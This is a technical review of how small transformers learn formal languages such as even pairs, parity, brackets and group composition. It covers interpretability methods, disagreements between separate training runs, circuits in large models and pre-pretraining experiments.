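*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) analyses joint training on even pairs, a language that depends on the order of symbols. A string of a's and b's belongs to the language if ab and ba together occur an even number of times. Each occurrence is a change of symbol, so the total is even exactly when the first and last symbols are equal. For example, aabba has one ab and one ba, and it starts and ends with a.

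Their network has one attention head, which reads from the last position, and a linear output layer. Every combination of symbol and position has its own coordinate. All the weights start at zero, and the network trains on all strings up to a maximum length L.

One-symbol strings drive the first training step because they always belong to the language, while the positive and negative examples among longer strings cancel out at first. This step therefore raises only the output score of the first position. That also biases the network towards "yes" on longer strings, which is wrong for half of them. Training then corrects this by lowering the scores of later positions and by shifting attention towards the first symbol when it matches the last one and away from it when it doesn't.

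In the second phase, the attention changes little and the output layer keeps growing. Many output layers could separate the two groups of strings, but gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the closest strings. This tendency toward one solution that the loss does not explicitly require is called an implicit bias.

### Rapid or slow attention

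The abstract of this study describes the attention layer as growing rapidly in the first phase, while Han and Ghoshdastidar cite it as an example of attention learning slowly early on. The theorem and its proof support both, because the two descriptions compare attention with different things.

At the first step, the output score of the first position rises, but the attention gradient is exactly zero, so attention starts to change later. After t steps of size η, the output score has grown in proportion to ηt. The gaps between attention scores are at least of order (ηt)², and the attention weights are at most of order L(ηt)². Since ηt stays below about 1/L in this phase, the attention weights stay smaller than the output score.

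"Rapidly" is accurate relative to the second phase, but the contrast is partly due to the training schedule. Huang, Liang and Yang divide the attention scores by a constant λ and make the step size for attention λ times larger in the first phase than afterwards. They justify this as an approximation of the Adam optimiser. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's joint training on even pairs, which used one step size throughout, the output led only very briefly, then attention grew just as fast and levelled off first.

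The claims about the loss are less secure. The abstract gives a rate of 1/t, while the theorem gives 1/√t. The proof also requires a large λ, which causes a problem. For any given middle, there are four strings that differ only in their first and last symbols. With uniform attention, a linear output layer cannot get all four right, because its outputs for the two strings whose first and last symbols match have the same sum as its outputs for the other two. So attention must move away from uniform, and the output layer must be large enough to magnify the difference this creates.

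By the study's own bounds, however, the attention shares move by at most order 1/λ, and the output weights grow to at most order λ^(2/3) in the period the theorem covers. The product of the two shrinks as λ grows, so the loss on these strings should stay close to that of guessing. This seems to contradict the conclusion that a large enough λ makes the loss as small as one likes.

In the experiments, the loss fell quickly towards zero, but the conditions differed from the theorem's. The experiments used λ = 2, strings of at most six symbols and a first phase of 100 steps, whereas the theorem's first phase would last on the order of two steps at that step size. The results support the description of the two phases more than they support the theorem's rates.

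### Parity as repeated comparison

One layer is enough for even pairs but not for parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity in a single pass, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows too slowly with input length. This limit doesn't apply if the transformer writes out intermediate steps.

Huang, Liang and Yang noticed that each step of parity is a comparison of two symbols, which a network trained on even pairs already performs. Let a stand for "even" and b for "odd". The network compares the first and last symbols and writes a if they are equal and b if they differ. An outside procedure then deletes the first symbol and runs the network again. For babb, which has three b's:

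1. In babb, the first and last symbols are equal, so the network writes a. Deleting the first symbol leaves abba.
2. In abba they are equal again, so it writes a, which leaves bbaa.
3. In bbaa they differ, so it writes b. The number of b's is odd.

A string of n symbols takes n − 1 comparisons, and the network needs no training on parity. But the network never has to find the next input, because the outside procedure deletes a symbol each time so that the next input is always in first place.

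Huang, Liang and Yang also trained a network that keeps the whole string and has to find the next input itself. When they trained it only on the written steps, the gradient vanished. Adding even-pairs examples on shorter strings solved this, because those examples push the output layer in a useful direction early in training. The position the network has to look up depends on the string's original length, which is fixed throughout training, so the proof covers parity at one length and doesn't show that the network learns a program for all lengths.

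In other theorems too, written steps make parity easier to learn. The error bound in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* grows exponentially with length when the model answers in a single pass, but only linearly when it writes out steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) studies the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits. It proves that a simplified one-layer model can learn the task with written steps and then give the answer directly, after a training schedule that removes the steps from the left. The model uses linear attention, which omits the usual exponential, so the two-layer minimum may not apply.

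### Training reduced to a few coordinates

Symmetry makes many of these proofs possible. In "contains s", swapping any two symbols other than s leaves the training data unchanged. If the weights for those symbols start equal, they stay equal, so Han and Ghoshdastidar follow four numbers instead of 2d. Musat and colleagues extend this idea to deeper networks in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*.

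They study tasks in which a network predicts the next symbol from short blocks earlier in the string. After `a b g h g`, for example, it should predict `h`. Relabelling the symbols consistently gives an equally likely string, so a matrix with one entry for each pair of symbols needs only a few different values, such as one for a symbol paired with itself and one for a symbol paired with its usual partner. Random gaps between blocks make positions interchangeable in a similar way.

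Musat and colleagues prove that if the weights start as a combination of such simple matrices, gradient descent on the average loss keeps them that way. For two layers with one head each, 28 numbers describe all the trained weights. Each number has a readable meaning, such as "attend to the previous position", much like the named primitives in D-RASP.

In their experiments, most of the learning happened along four of these directions. Three together form an induction head, and the fourth memorises each symbol's usual partner. The memorised rule appeared first and slowed down the induction head, because strings that the network already gets right contribute almost no gradient. If r is the share of queries about rare symbols and v is the share of the other queries where the usual partner is wrong, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to about

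r + (1 − r)v

of its original size. If both shares are 10%, it shrinks to 19%. When a relevant pair occurs several times in the context, the gradient grows roughly in proportion, provided that the context is long.

The starting weights also affect which circuit a network learns. A three-layer network can form an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two starting weights and found sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large starting weight that it does not use itself, so knowing which circuit starts out strongest is not enough to predict which one the network will learn.

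The coordinates can also show which circuit a network has learned. Musat and colleagues used them to find the four expected units and three helpers in the five-layer network that chains two lookups. They projected its weights onto 1,428 directions and repeatedly removed the direction whose removal did the least harm. In a second network trained on the same task, this left five directions, which used layers 1 to 3 instead of layers 1 to 4 and kept 84.4% accuracy, against 90.6% for the whole network. Because removing directions changes the network's behaviour, this is stronger evidence than finding a familiar pattern in the weights.

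The theorem does not prove that a network starting elsewhere will move towards these simple combinations, although the trained networks did. It also assumes fixed value matrices, and the main proof leaves out feedforward layers. An exact version of the construction needs vectors whose length grows by a factor of one plus the number of heads at each layer. With four layers of four heads, it would need vectors of length 20,000, while the five-layer networks had vectors of length 1,024. Many formal languages also lack the necessary symmetry. For example, an opening and a closing bracket are not interchangeable.

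### How far the proofs are from deeper networks

Theorems about training several layers simplify the training in other ways. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that gradient descent finds an induction head in a two-layer transformer, but it trains only the most important parts and treats the rest as already close to optimal. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains a transformer with log₂ k layers to compute parity on k bits, using as many stages as layers and supervision for intermediate results. It also shows that without such supervision, no iterative method with a polynomial number of samples and queries does better than guessing.

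In these cases, the researcher supplies some of what an ordinary network has to discover. The two-layer networks for binary increment had to learn several interdependent steps at the same time. None of these theorems explains how joint training from random weights produces such a chain of steps.

The dependence between parts does carry over to networks of any depth, because changing where a head attends can reduce the loss only if later layers treat the attended positions differently. How long this delays the learning of attention in a deeper network is an open question. To test it, a researcher could train a two-layer network on nested brackets, freeze either the attention weights or the later layers for the first few hundred steps, and compare how soon the network learns to match brackets. If freezing attention barely delays this but freezing the later layers delays it a lot, the order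 proved for one layer probably holds for two layers as well. If both cause similar delays, random starting weights may already give the heads enough to learn from.

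## When separate training runs learn different programs

An analysis of a trained network, unlike a theorem about training, covers only that network. Another run may turn out differently, as happened when Li and colleagues changed the order of the training data and when Huang and colleagues changed the random seed. Researchers therefore have to check how much of their explanation of one network holds for another.

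### A second way to match brackets

A network can choose the next closing bracket by attending to the latest unclosed bracket and copying its type, as Sharma and colleagues' networks did. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-layer transformer can also solve the task with uniform attention, which does not match brackets.

In their construction, the first layer works out the depth of each bracket. The second layer gives every combination of bracket type and depth its own direction. An opening bracket adds +1 along its direction, and the closing bracket that matches it adds −1. For `([]`, the contributions are:

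- `(` adds +1 along "round, depth 1".
- `[` adds +1 along "square, depth 2".
- `]` adds −1 along "square, depth 2".

Only "round, depth 1" remains, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. Uniform attention divides the sum by the string's length, but layer normalisation scales it back up. If depth is limited, the number of directions is finite, and the feedforward layer can read off the deepest remaining bracket.

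This also works when attention isn't uniform. If `[` gets twice as much attention as its partner `]`, the network can make the value vector of `]` twice as long. The two still cancel if the attention ratio is the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They prove that any two-layer transformer that predicts perfectly at every length must meet it, provided that the first layer passes on only type and depth and every bracket contributes something to the attention output.

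The proof borrows an idea from the pumping lemma, a standard tool for regular languages that repeats part of a string as often as one likes:

1. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket and has another bracket still open. Insert β copies of a matched pair such as `[]` earlier in the string. The correct next closing bracket stays the same.
2. If the pair doesn't cancel, each copy adds the same nonzero vector u to the attention sum, which becomes v + βu.
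3. Layer normalisation keeps only the direction of this sum. As β grows, the direction approaches that of u.
4. The vector u doesn't depend on which bracket is still open. For a large enough β, the network therefore gives almost the same output whether `(` or `[` needs closing, and one of the two answers must be wrong.

So u has to be zero. A network can meet the condition in many ways, including with attention patterns that look almost random.

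### What the trained networks did

Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer, one-head transformers on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 4. All the networks got at least 97% of closing brackets right, but most of their attention patterns did not pick out the matching bracket.

To measure the variation, they trained each design from 40 random initialisations and summed the squared differences between the attention weights of two networks on a 16-symbol string. The average was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24.

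The networks disagree, but these numbers may exaggerate how different their programs are. Two networks that put all their attention on different symbols at every position would score around 30, so the random patterns in this comparison must spread their attention widely. The test string, `[[[[]]]](((())))`, also never has unclosed brackets of both types at once, so a network that attends to the wrong unclosed bracket still gets the right type.

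The number of bracket types may explain why Sharma and colleagues' networks did attend to the matching bracket. The cancelling method needs a direction for every combination of type and depth. That makes 8 directions in Wen and colleagues' language but 200 in Sharma and colleagues' simplest one, where the vectors had only 64 coordinates. Researchers could test this explanation by training one architecture on languages with progressively more bracket types.

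Even a readable attention pattern can be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, and its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. But copying requires only the current symbol, which the residual stream already carries, so the model could copy the string without using attention.

They also prove that you can't always tell what a network does from a single weight matrix. Setting some of a large random transformer's weights to zero can make it approximate either of two different networks, and any one chosen matrix can be the same in both pruned versions. This is weaker evidence about trained networks than the bracket experiments, because it concerns pruned random networks and the shared matrix may be in a layer that does almost nothing.

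Wen and colleagues object to methods that inspect one component by itself, but they accept that circuit-level analysis of a particular network can work. They also found that networks that violated their balance condition less were more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 symbols. Penalising networks for changing their output when a balanced string was added in front reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. So networks with very different attention patterns can still share a testable property.

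### Algorithmic cores

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks systematically for such common properties. An algorithmic core is a small subspace of a network's activations that is necessary and sufficient for the task. The method has three steps.

The first step finds candidate directions. Let H be a matrix with one row of activations per input, after subtracting the mean, and let J contain the rates at which the output scores change when each activation changes. The singular value decomposition

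H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them and how strongly the output responds. A direction that varies a lot but has no effect on the output ranks low, and so does one that would affect the output but hardly ever varies. The second step tests the top-ranked directions by ablation. They are sufficient if the network stays accurate with only these directions, and necessary if removing them reduces accuracy to about chance. The third step fits a matrix A that predicts how the core's coordinates z change from one step to the next, zₜ₊₁ ≈ A zₜ. The eigenvalues of A don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so they can be compared across networks.

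The simplest test used a Markov chain, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Four symbols formed a cycle, and at each step the chain repeated the current symbol with probability 0.75 or moved to the next symbol in the cycle with probability 0.25. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with 64-dimensional activations and found a three-dimensional core in each. Accuracy was 74.8% for the full networks, the same with only the core kept, and 24% to 26% with the core removed.

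The three cores lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces, with angles between 76° and 89°, but they held almost the same information. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate best, gave two correlations of 0.999 and a third between 0.93 and 0.96 for each pair of cores. The cores' eigenvalues also matched those of the chain, 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5, to within 0.02.

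Even random subspaces can have high correlations, because there are only four symbols to encode. In a follow-up with 12 seeds, random three-dimensional subspaces had average first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65. Only the third correlation clearly distinguished the cores (0.95) from the random subspaces (0.16). Principal component analysis, which uses only variance, found the same cores.

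The matching eigenvalues also don't show that the networks compute the chain's transitions. Fitting A to one-hot vectors of the input symbols would give the same eigenvalues, because the symbols already follow the chain. A network whose core only stores the current symbol would therefore pass this test. The experiment is good evidence that the networks store the same small set of distinctions in different places, but the task is too simple to reveal much of a program.

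Schiffman also ran a harder test, training three two-layer transformers on half of the 2,809 possible sums in addition modulo 53. All three grokked by about epoch 800, and cores that passed both ablation tests appeared at the same time. To find out how each core represents numbers, Schiffman averaged its activations for each answer c and fitted a matrix that turns the average for c into the average for c + 1. After grokking, the matrix's eigenvalues lay on the unit circle, so adding 1 corresponds to a set of rotations, which differed across the three networks.

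As training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed during this growth, but breaking the network required removing more and more dimensions. The cores stayed compact in copies of the networks where Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking.

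Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes a core bigger because the penalty grows with the square of each rotation's strength. Suppose one rotation of strength 1 separates the right answer from the wrong ones well enough, with a penalty of 1² = 1. Two equally useful rotations of strength ½ separate them equally well, with a total penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½. Weight decay therefore favours using every available rotation, up to the maximum of 26.

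Schiffman reports that the number of rotations approached 26 by the end of training. This is weaker evidence than the ablations, because once the core has about 50 dimensions, some matrix can shift almost any set of 53 averages by one step. Still, a description such as "this network adds with seven rotations" could be wrong for another seed, or for the same network a few thousand epochs later.

### The dispute over group multiplication

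Two teams can also disagree about essentially the same networks. The best-known case involves networks that take two permutations of five objects and output their composition, one of 120 possible answers. The networks have one hidden layer and no attention, but the disagreement is about evidence that researchers also use to study transformers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing permutations. The simplest useful one assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, and another uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

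trace( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹) )

which is highest when c is the composition of a and b. In their main network, the scores from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. The embeddings had rank 17, which is the number of entries in one 4 × 4 matrix and one 1 × 1 matrix.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks with the same architecture and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from multiplying +1 and −1. In their account, the neurons work with cosets, sets such as "all permutations that send 1 to 5".

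A neuron can test whether the composition sends 1 to 5, which happens when the first permutation sends 1 to some k and the second sends that k to 5. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on k. The second contributes the negative of the number for whichever value it sends to 5. The two contributions sum to zero exactly when the composition sends 1 to 5. Enough neurons of this kind rule out every wrong answer.

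Stander and colleagues supported this with interventions. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs of both contributions left it at 100%. They also replaced the activation function, which sets negative sums to zero, with the absolute value. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, as one would expect if all that matters is whether a sum is zero. Finally, they showed that counting shared cosets would also produce outputs that correlate with the traces, so much of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts.

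In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but neither had explained how the neurons work together. The matrices of the 4 × 4 representation shuffle a set of five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and 25 neurons cover all the pairs. A neuron's values come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The values also repeat within cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, because many permutations move a given vector to the same place.

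This also explained the old puzzle of why networks learn one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of vectors has 5 members for the common one and 10 for the rarer one, so they need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning each one into a proof about the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation, calculated how far it scores right answers above wrong ones, and bounded how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If the explanation is good, the proof guarantees high accuracy and takes less time than trying every input.

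Across 100 new networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The paper's own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as trying every input. For roughly half the networks, the paper's explanation guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks lacked some pairs of vectors or combined them inconsistently, so different runs had probably learned different versions of the program.

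A bound of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, since the calculation may be too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account can't explain, and the results were in the same direction. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for that account. The later work settled what the individual neurons do and, for about half the networks, how they combine.

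A theorem now explains part of the variation between seeds. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a similar network whose neurons square their inputs, trained on every possible pair. They prove that each neuron almost surely ends up with a single representation (together with its complex conjugate), and that the random starting weights determine which one. When the order of composition doesn't matter, as in modular addition, the neuron ends up with the representation that was strongest at the start.

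This fits what Chughtai and colleagues called weak universality. Their networks all used representations from the same family, but which ones they learned, and in what order, varied with the random seed. The theorem doesn't cover the activation function used in the disputed networks, and it doesn't explain why their neurons use finite sets of vectors.

### When two explanations count as the same

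The dispute lasted partly because nobody had defined when two explanations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets researchers ask whether two networks share a program without knowing what the program is.

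Sun and Toneva sample implementations because nobody can list them all. They create variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the program intact. They then compare activations, treating two networks as similar if a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. A pair of networks scores near 1 if a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, and 0 if it is always more similar to its own variants.

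They checked the method on six hand-written RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. With 100 variants of each program, pairs of networks with the same program scored high, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with a sorting and a counting program averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to capture degrees of similarity, although it's unclear where to draw the line between "same" and "different".

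The check doesn't cover independently trained networks, which are the hard case. A variant that shares most of its weights with the original is easier to match to it than a network trained from another seed, even if both run the same program. On modular addition, the method would probably also separate two networks that use different rotations, because no linear map turns one set of rotations into another. Those networks run the same program only if the choice of rotation doesn't count as part of it, which the researcher has to decide before comparing them.

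### How many runs, and what to claim

If n runs all show the same program, other programs could still make up a share of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of all runs, at 95% confidence:

| Runs that all agree | Share of runs that could still differ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three runs, the number used in Schiffman's main experiments, are enough to show that a result can recur, but not that it usually does. Ten runs are a reasonable minimum for a small transformer, but a claim about what training typically produces needs about 30. The runs should vary the order of the data as well as the starting weights. The results apply only to the architecture and training settings used, since changing the position encoding or weight decay can change them.

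A researcher can avoid analysing all 30 networks from scratch by first grouping them according to their errors on long strings and on strings chosen to separate the candidate programs, then studying one or two networks from each group closely. The explanation should make a prediction that is quick to test on all the others, such as which intervention breaks the network. The researcher should report the runs that fail this test and how many there were.

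Head numbers, directions and attention patterns belong only in claims about a single network. A claim about a training setup should state which features recur across runs and how often, for example "28 of 30 networks add by rotation, using between 5 and 12 rotations". A claim about every network that solves the task needs a proof, like the one for the balance condition. Even that proof doesn't show whether a network cancels its brackets under uniform attention or looks up each bracket's match.

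## What carries over to large language models

Most of the networks in the previous sections had a few layers and learned one formal language, whereas a large language model has dozens of layers and learns from many kinds of text. Work on small networks could still matter for large models in three ways: large models may contain the same mechanisms, the same methods of analysis may work on them, or training on a formal language may change how a model learns natural language. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, researchers could apply a method successfully to a large model and find a different algorithm from the one in small networks.

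### Brackets inside a pretrained model

The most direct comparison is to test a language model on a formal language it was never specifically trained on. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) does this with nested brackets and Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text and code. With four kinds of bracket, the model's most probable next token was the right closing bracket about 60% of the time. In 77% of its errors it predicted an opening bracket, which is legal at most of these positions. When only the four closing brackets were compared, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

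The model has 128 attention heads and 16 feedforward layers. Using ablation, probes and patching, Ji and colleagues assigned 26 of these 144 components to five stages:

1. Layer 0 encodes the symbols.
2. Layers 1 to 5, mainly their feedforward parts, update a record of the open brackets.
3. Five attention heads in later layers read which kind of bracket must close next.
4. The feedforward part of layer 11 turns this into a closing bracket.
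5. The last three feedforward layers adjust the prediction.

They then fitted a 24-dimensional subspace to the record of open brackets. Removing this subspace from the components that write the record lowered the share of correct closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left the share at 58.4% or higher. The model clearly uses something in this subspace. But the subspace covers the whole stack, including the top bracket, so the result does not show that the model uses the brackets below the top one.

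The mechanism only partly matches those in small networks. The third-stage heads do what second-layer attention did in Sharma and colleagues' networks. A record of all open brackets is closer to Wen and colleagues' construction, in which matched brackets cancel, leaving only the open ones.

A probe could also read nesting depth from layer 2 before any training, explaining 86% of its variation, probably because attention with random weights is close to uniform and already averages over the brackets. For the distance to the latest unclosed bracket, the variation explained rose from 3% before training to 68% at the end.

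The study mainly aimed to compare this circuit with a measure from singular learning theory, which describes a trained network by the shape of the loss around its weights. The local learning coefficient λ measures roughly how many directions in weight space the data constrain. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. Components that matter more for brackets should have more tightly constrained weights.

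At the end of training, the ranking of the 144 components by estimated λ had a correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing them. Ji and colleagues also tracked a simpler measure, the curvature of the loss, across 154 checkpoints. Changes in curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing a component, but much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. For brackets in natural text, the correlation between the λ ranking and the effect of removal fell from 0.64 to 0.16. They did not identify a circuit for natural text, so the model may process brackets in real code differently.

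### Agreement and names in six models

Core extraction is the search for a small subspace that is necessary and sufficient for a task. Schiffman applied it to six pretrained models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2. For subject–verb agreement, the core in the late layers of every model was a single direction.

Schiffman measured how often a plural prompt gave "are" and "were" a greater advantage over "is" and "was" than a singular prompt did. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. Keeping only the core direction left a score of at least 0.91. Flipping the activations along it lowered the score to 0.10 or less, so the preference was usually reversed. After "The key next to the cabinets", the flip lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman applied the flip throughout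 longer texts, the models also made errors with other verbs, as in "artificial intelligence have".

Removing the direction lowered the score to 0.25 or less. A model with no information about grammatical number should score 0.5, so something that remained, perhaps the number of the nearer noun, must have favoured the wrong verb. The prompts' positions along the direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families, and the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman controlled for the number of both nouns.

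This is good evidence that different models store grammatical number in a similar form shortly before choosing a verb. It is weaker evidence that they share an algorithm, because the model must already have found the subject by then. In Sharma and colleagues' small agreement networks, attention found the subject.

Schiffman's other task takes several steps. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A core at the last word was sufficient for this prediction, and flipping it switched the predicted name, but removing it had little effect on performance. Schiffman then extracted cores at two places, the repeated name and the last word, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Keeping only these cores preserved the behaviour on new sentences and names, flipping either one switched the predicted name, and removing both brought the score close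 to chance.

A matrix A links the two cores:

z_last ≈ average z_last + A (z_repeat − average z_repeat)

Here z_repeat and z_last are the coordinates of the cores at the two places. Schiffman fitted the matrix A to ordinary runs and then swapped the first core between prompts. The matrix predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the second core. A matrix transferred from another model predicted 60% on average, while the model's own matrix predicted 77%.

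This is stronger evidence of a shared computation because A predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. But A summarises everything that happens between the two places and does not explain how the model detects that a name has appeared before.

Core extraction therefore works on large models, but the researcher has to choose a task and a score first. Schiffman calls this approach "hypothesis-driven" and has no systematic way to scale it up.

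### Training on brackets before text

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tested whether a model learns natural language faster if it first trains on a formal language, a method called pre-pretraining. They expected a formal language to help if it has a hierarchical structure, as human syntax does, and also has a C-RASP program, which suggests that transformers can learn it robustly. They trained models with 160 million parameters on one of four languages and then on about 665 million tokens of web text:

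| Formal language | Hierarchical | Has a C-RASP program | Effect on learning from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved brackets, 64 kinds | yes | yes | helped most |
| Nested brackets, 64 kinds | yes | no | helped |
| One kind of bracket | yes | yes | helped less |
| A string followed by its copy | no | no | did not help |

The results are stronger evidence that hierarchy matters than that having a C-RASP program does. Nested brackets of 64 kinds have no C-RASP program, but they helped learning more than brackets of a single kind, which do have one. Random strings made learning worse, as did too much training on brackets. For interleaved brackets, the best amount was only 500 steps.

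In the largest experiment, a model with a billion parameters trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text. A model that first saw about 30 million tokens of interleaved brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. The final loss improved by much less, about 0.6% according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026). Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to many tokens.

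Hu and colleagues also identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After training on text, the model did better with only these heads than with only a random half. So the heads stayed important, but they may not have kept running the same program.

### Three attempts to confirm the gain

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) point out in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* that the billion-parameter result came from one run. They repeated the experiment with English and five other European languages, using two tokenizers (programs that divide text into tokens), several model sizes and three random seeds. Their smallest English models gained in all three runs in seven of eight setups. For the other languages, 13 of 40 setups gained in all three runs, six lost in all three, and the rest had mixed results. If the method had no effect, about five of the 40 would gain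 in all three runs by chance.

The most reliable setup used nested brackets of 128 kinds and the Llama tokenizer, and it produced gains in every run for all six languages. With this tokenizer, nested brackets usually beat interleaved ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The other tokenizer splits the numbers that stand for brackets into digits, so models using it effectively trained on a different formal language.

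In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and tested them on reading comprehension, science questions, common sense and word prediction. Pre-pretraining on interleaved brackets raised the average score by 0.8 to 1.4 points at the three smaller sizes and by 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters. On one text mixture, a 3-billion-parameter model pre-pretrained on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model without brackets reached only 62.0 after 84 billion.

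Yamaguchi and colleagues doubt that the gain comes from a better grasp of grammar. Across 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, only one improvement on a grammar test was larger than its variation between checkpoints, compared with seven on a test of repeating an earlier list. They conclude that models learn from brackets to retrieve information from far back in the text. However, this explanation doesn't account for Hu and colleagues' finding that copying a string did not help, even though it also requires long-range retrieval.

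Stern and colleagues are the most sceptical. They first reproduced a published gain from pre-pretraining on cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change by fixed rules. This pre-pretraining improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the spread of the random starting values in the embedding matrix. This improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0%, and the difference between it and the pre-pretrained model disappeared.

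With well-chosen starting weights, training on brackets first still helped models that were then trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those trained on a billion. When Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, using all of it on text always gave a loss on new text at least as low as using some of it on brackets. Even repeating the same 100 million tokens of text worked better than training on brackets. The models also began to lose their ability to handle brackets as soon as training on text began. Mixing brackets into every batch prevented this but did not significantly improve the models' language.

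Extra computation alone cannot explain Yamaguchi and colleagues' result, because their bracket training used only about a billion tokens and saved at least 21 billion. But they did not vary the starting weights, and they measured benchmark scores, while Stern and colleagues relied mainly on loss. Repeating the larger experiment with several sets of starting weights would test whether the benefit is real or only makes up for a weak baseline. Even a reliable benefit would not show that the final model contains the bracket program, since bracket training might simply provide better starting weights.

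### No short program for the whole model

A network trained on one formal language learns one task, so a single short program may describe it. A language model learns grammar, facts, arithmetic, programming and much else at once, from data with no known set of rules. The whole model may have no description much shorter than its weights, in which case better decompilation methods would not find one.

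Huang and colleagues reply that a large model may still contain short subprograms. Induction heads, the cores for names, and the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B all fit this idea, although Ji and colleagues do not present the bracket circuit that way. That circuit also shows the limits of the reply. Restricting its outputs to the identified variables preserved only 76% of the model's preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. The model's most common error was to predict an opening bracket, so knowing how it chooses among closing brackets does not explain when it will predict one. Explaining a large model through its subprograms would also require knowing which one controls the output in a given context.

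### Complete explanations or nearer-term safety work

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations of models. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand all of a network's mechanisms, but it now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less.

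Cammarata (2026) is more hopeful about explaining networks in detail, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. This would remove one obstacle, but the dispute over group multiplication showed that people can understand a network's neurons without understanding its program.

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) shows how far away complete explanations are by a strict standard. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studied small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. They believe they more or less fully understand networks with up to 32 parameters, but they failed to reach that understanding of one with 432. Hilton thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models.

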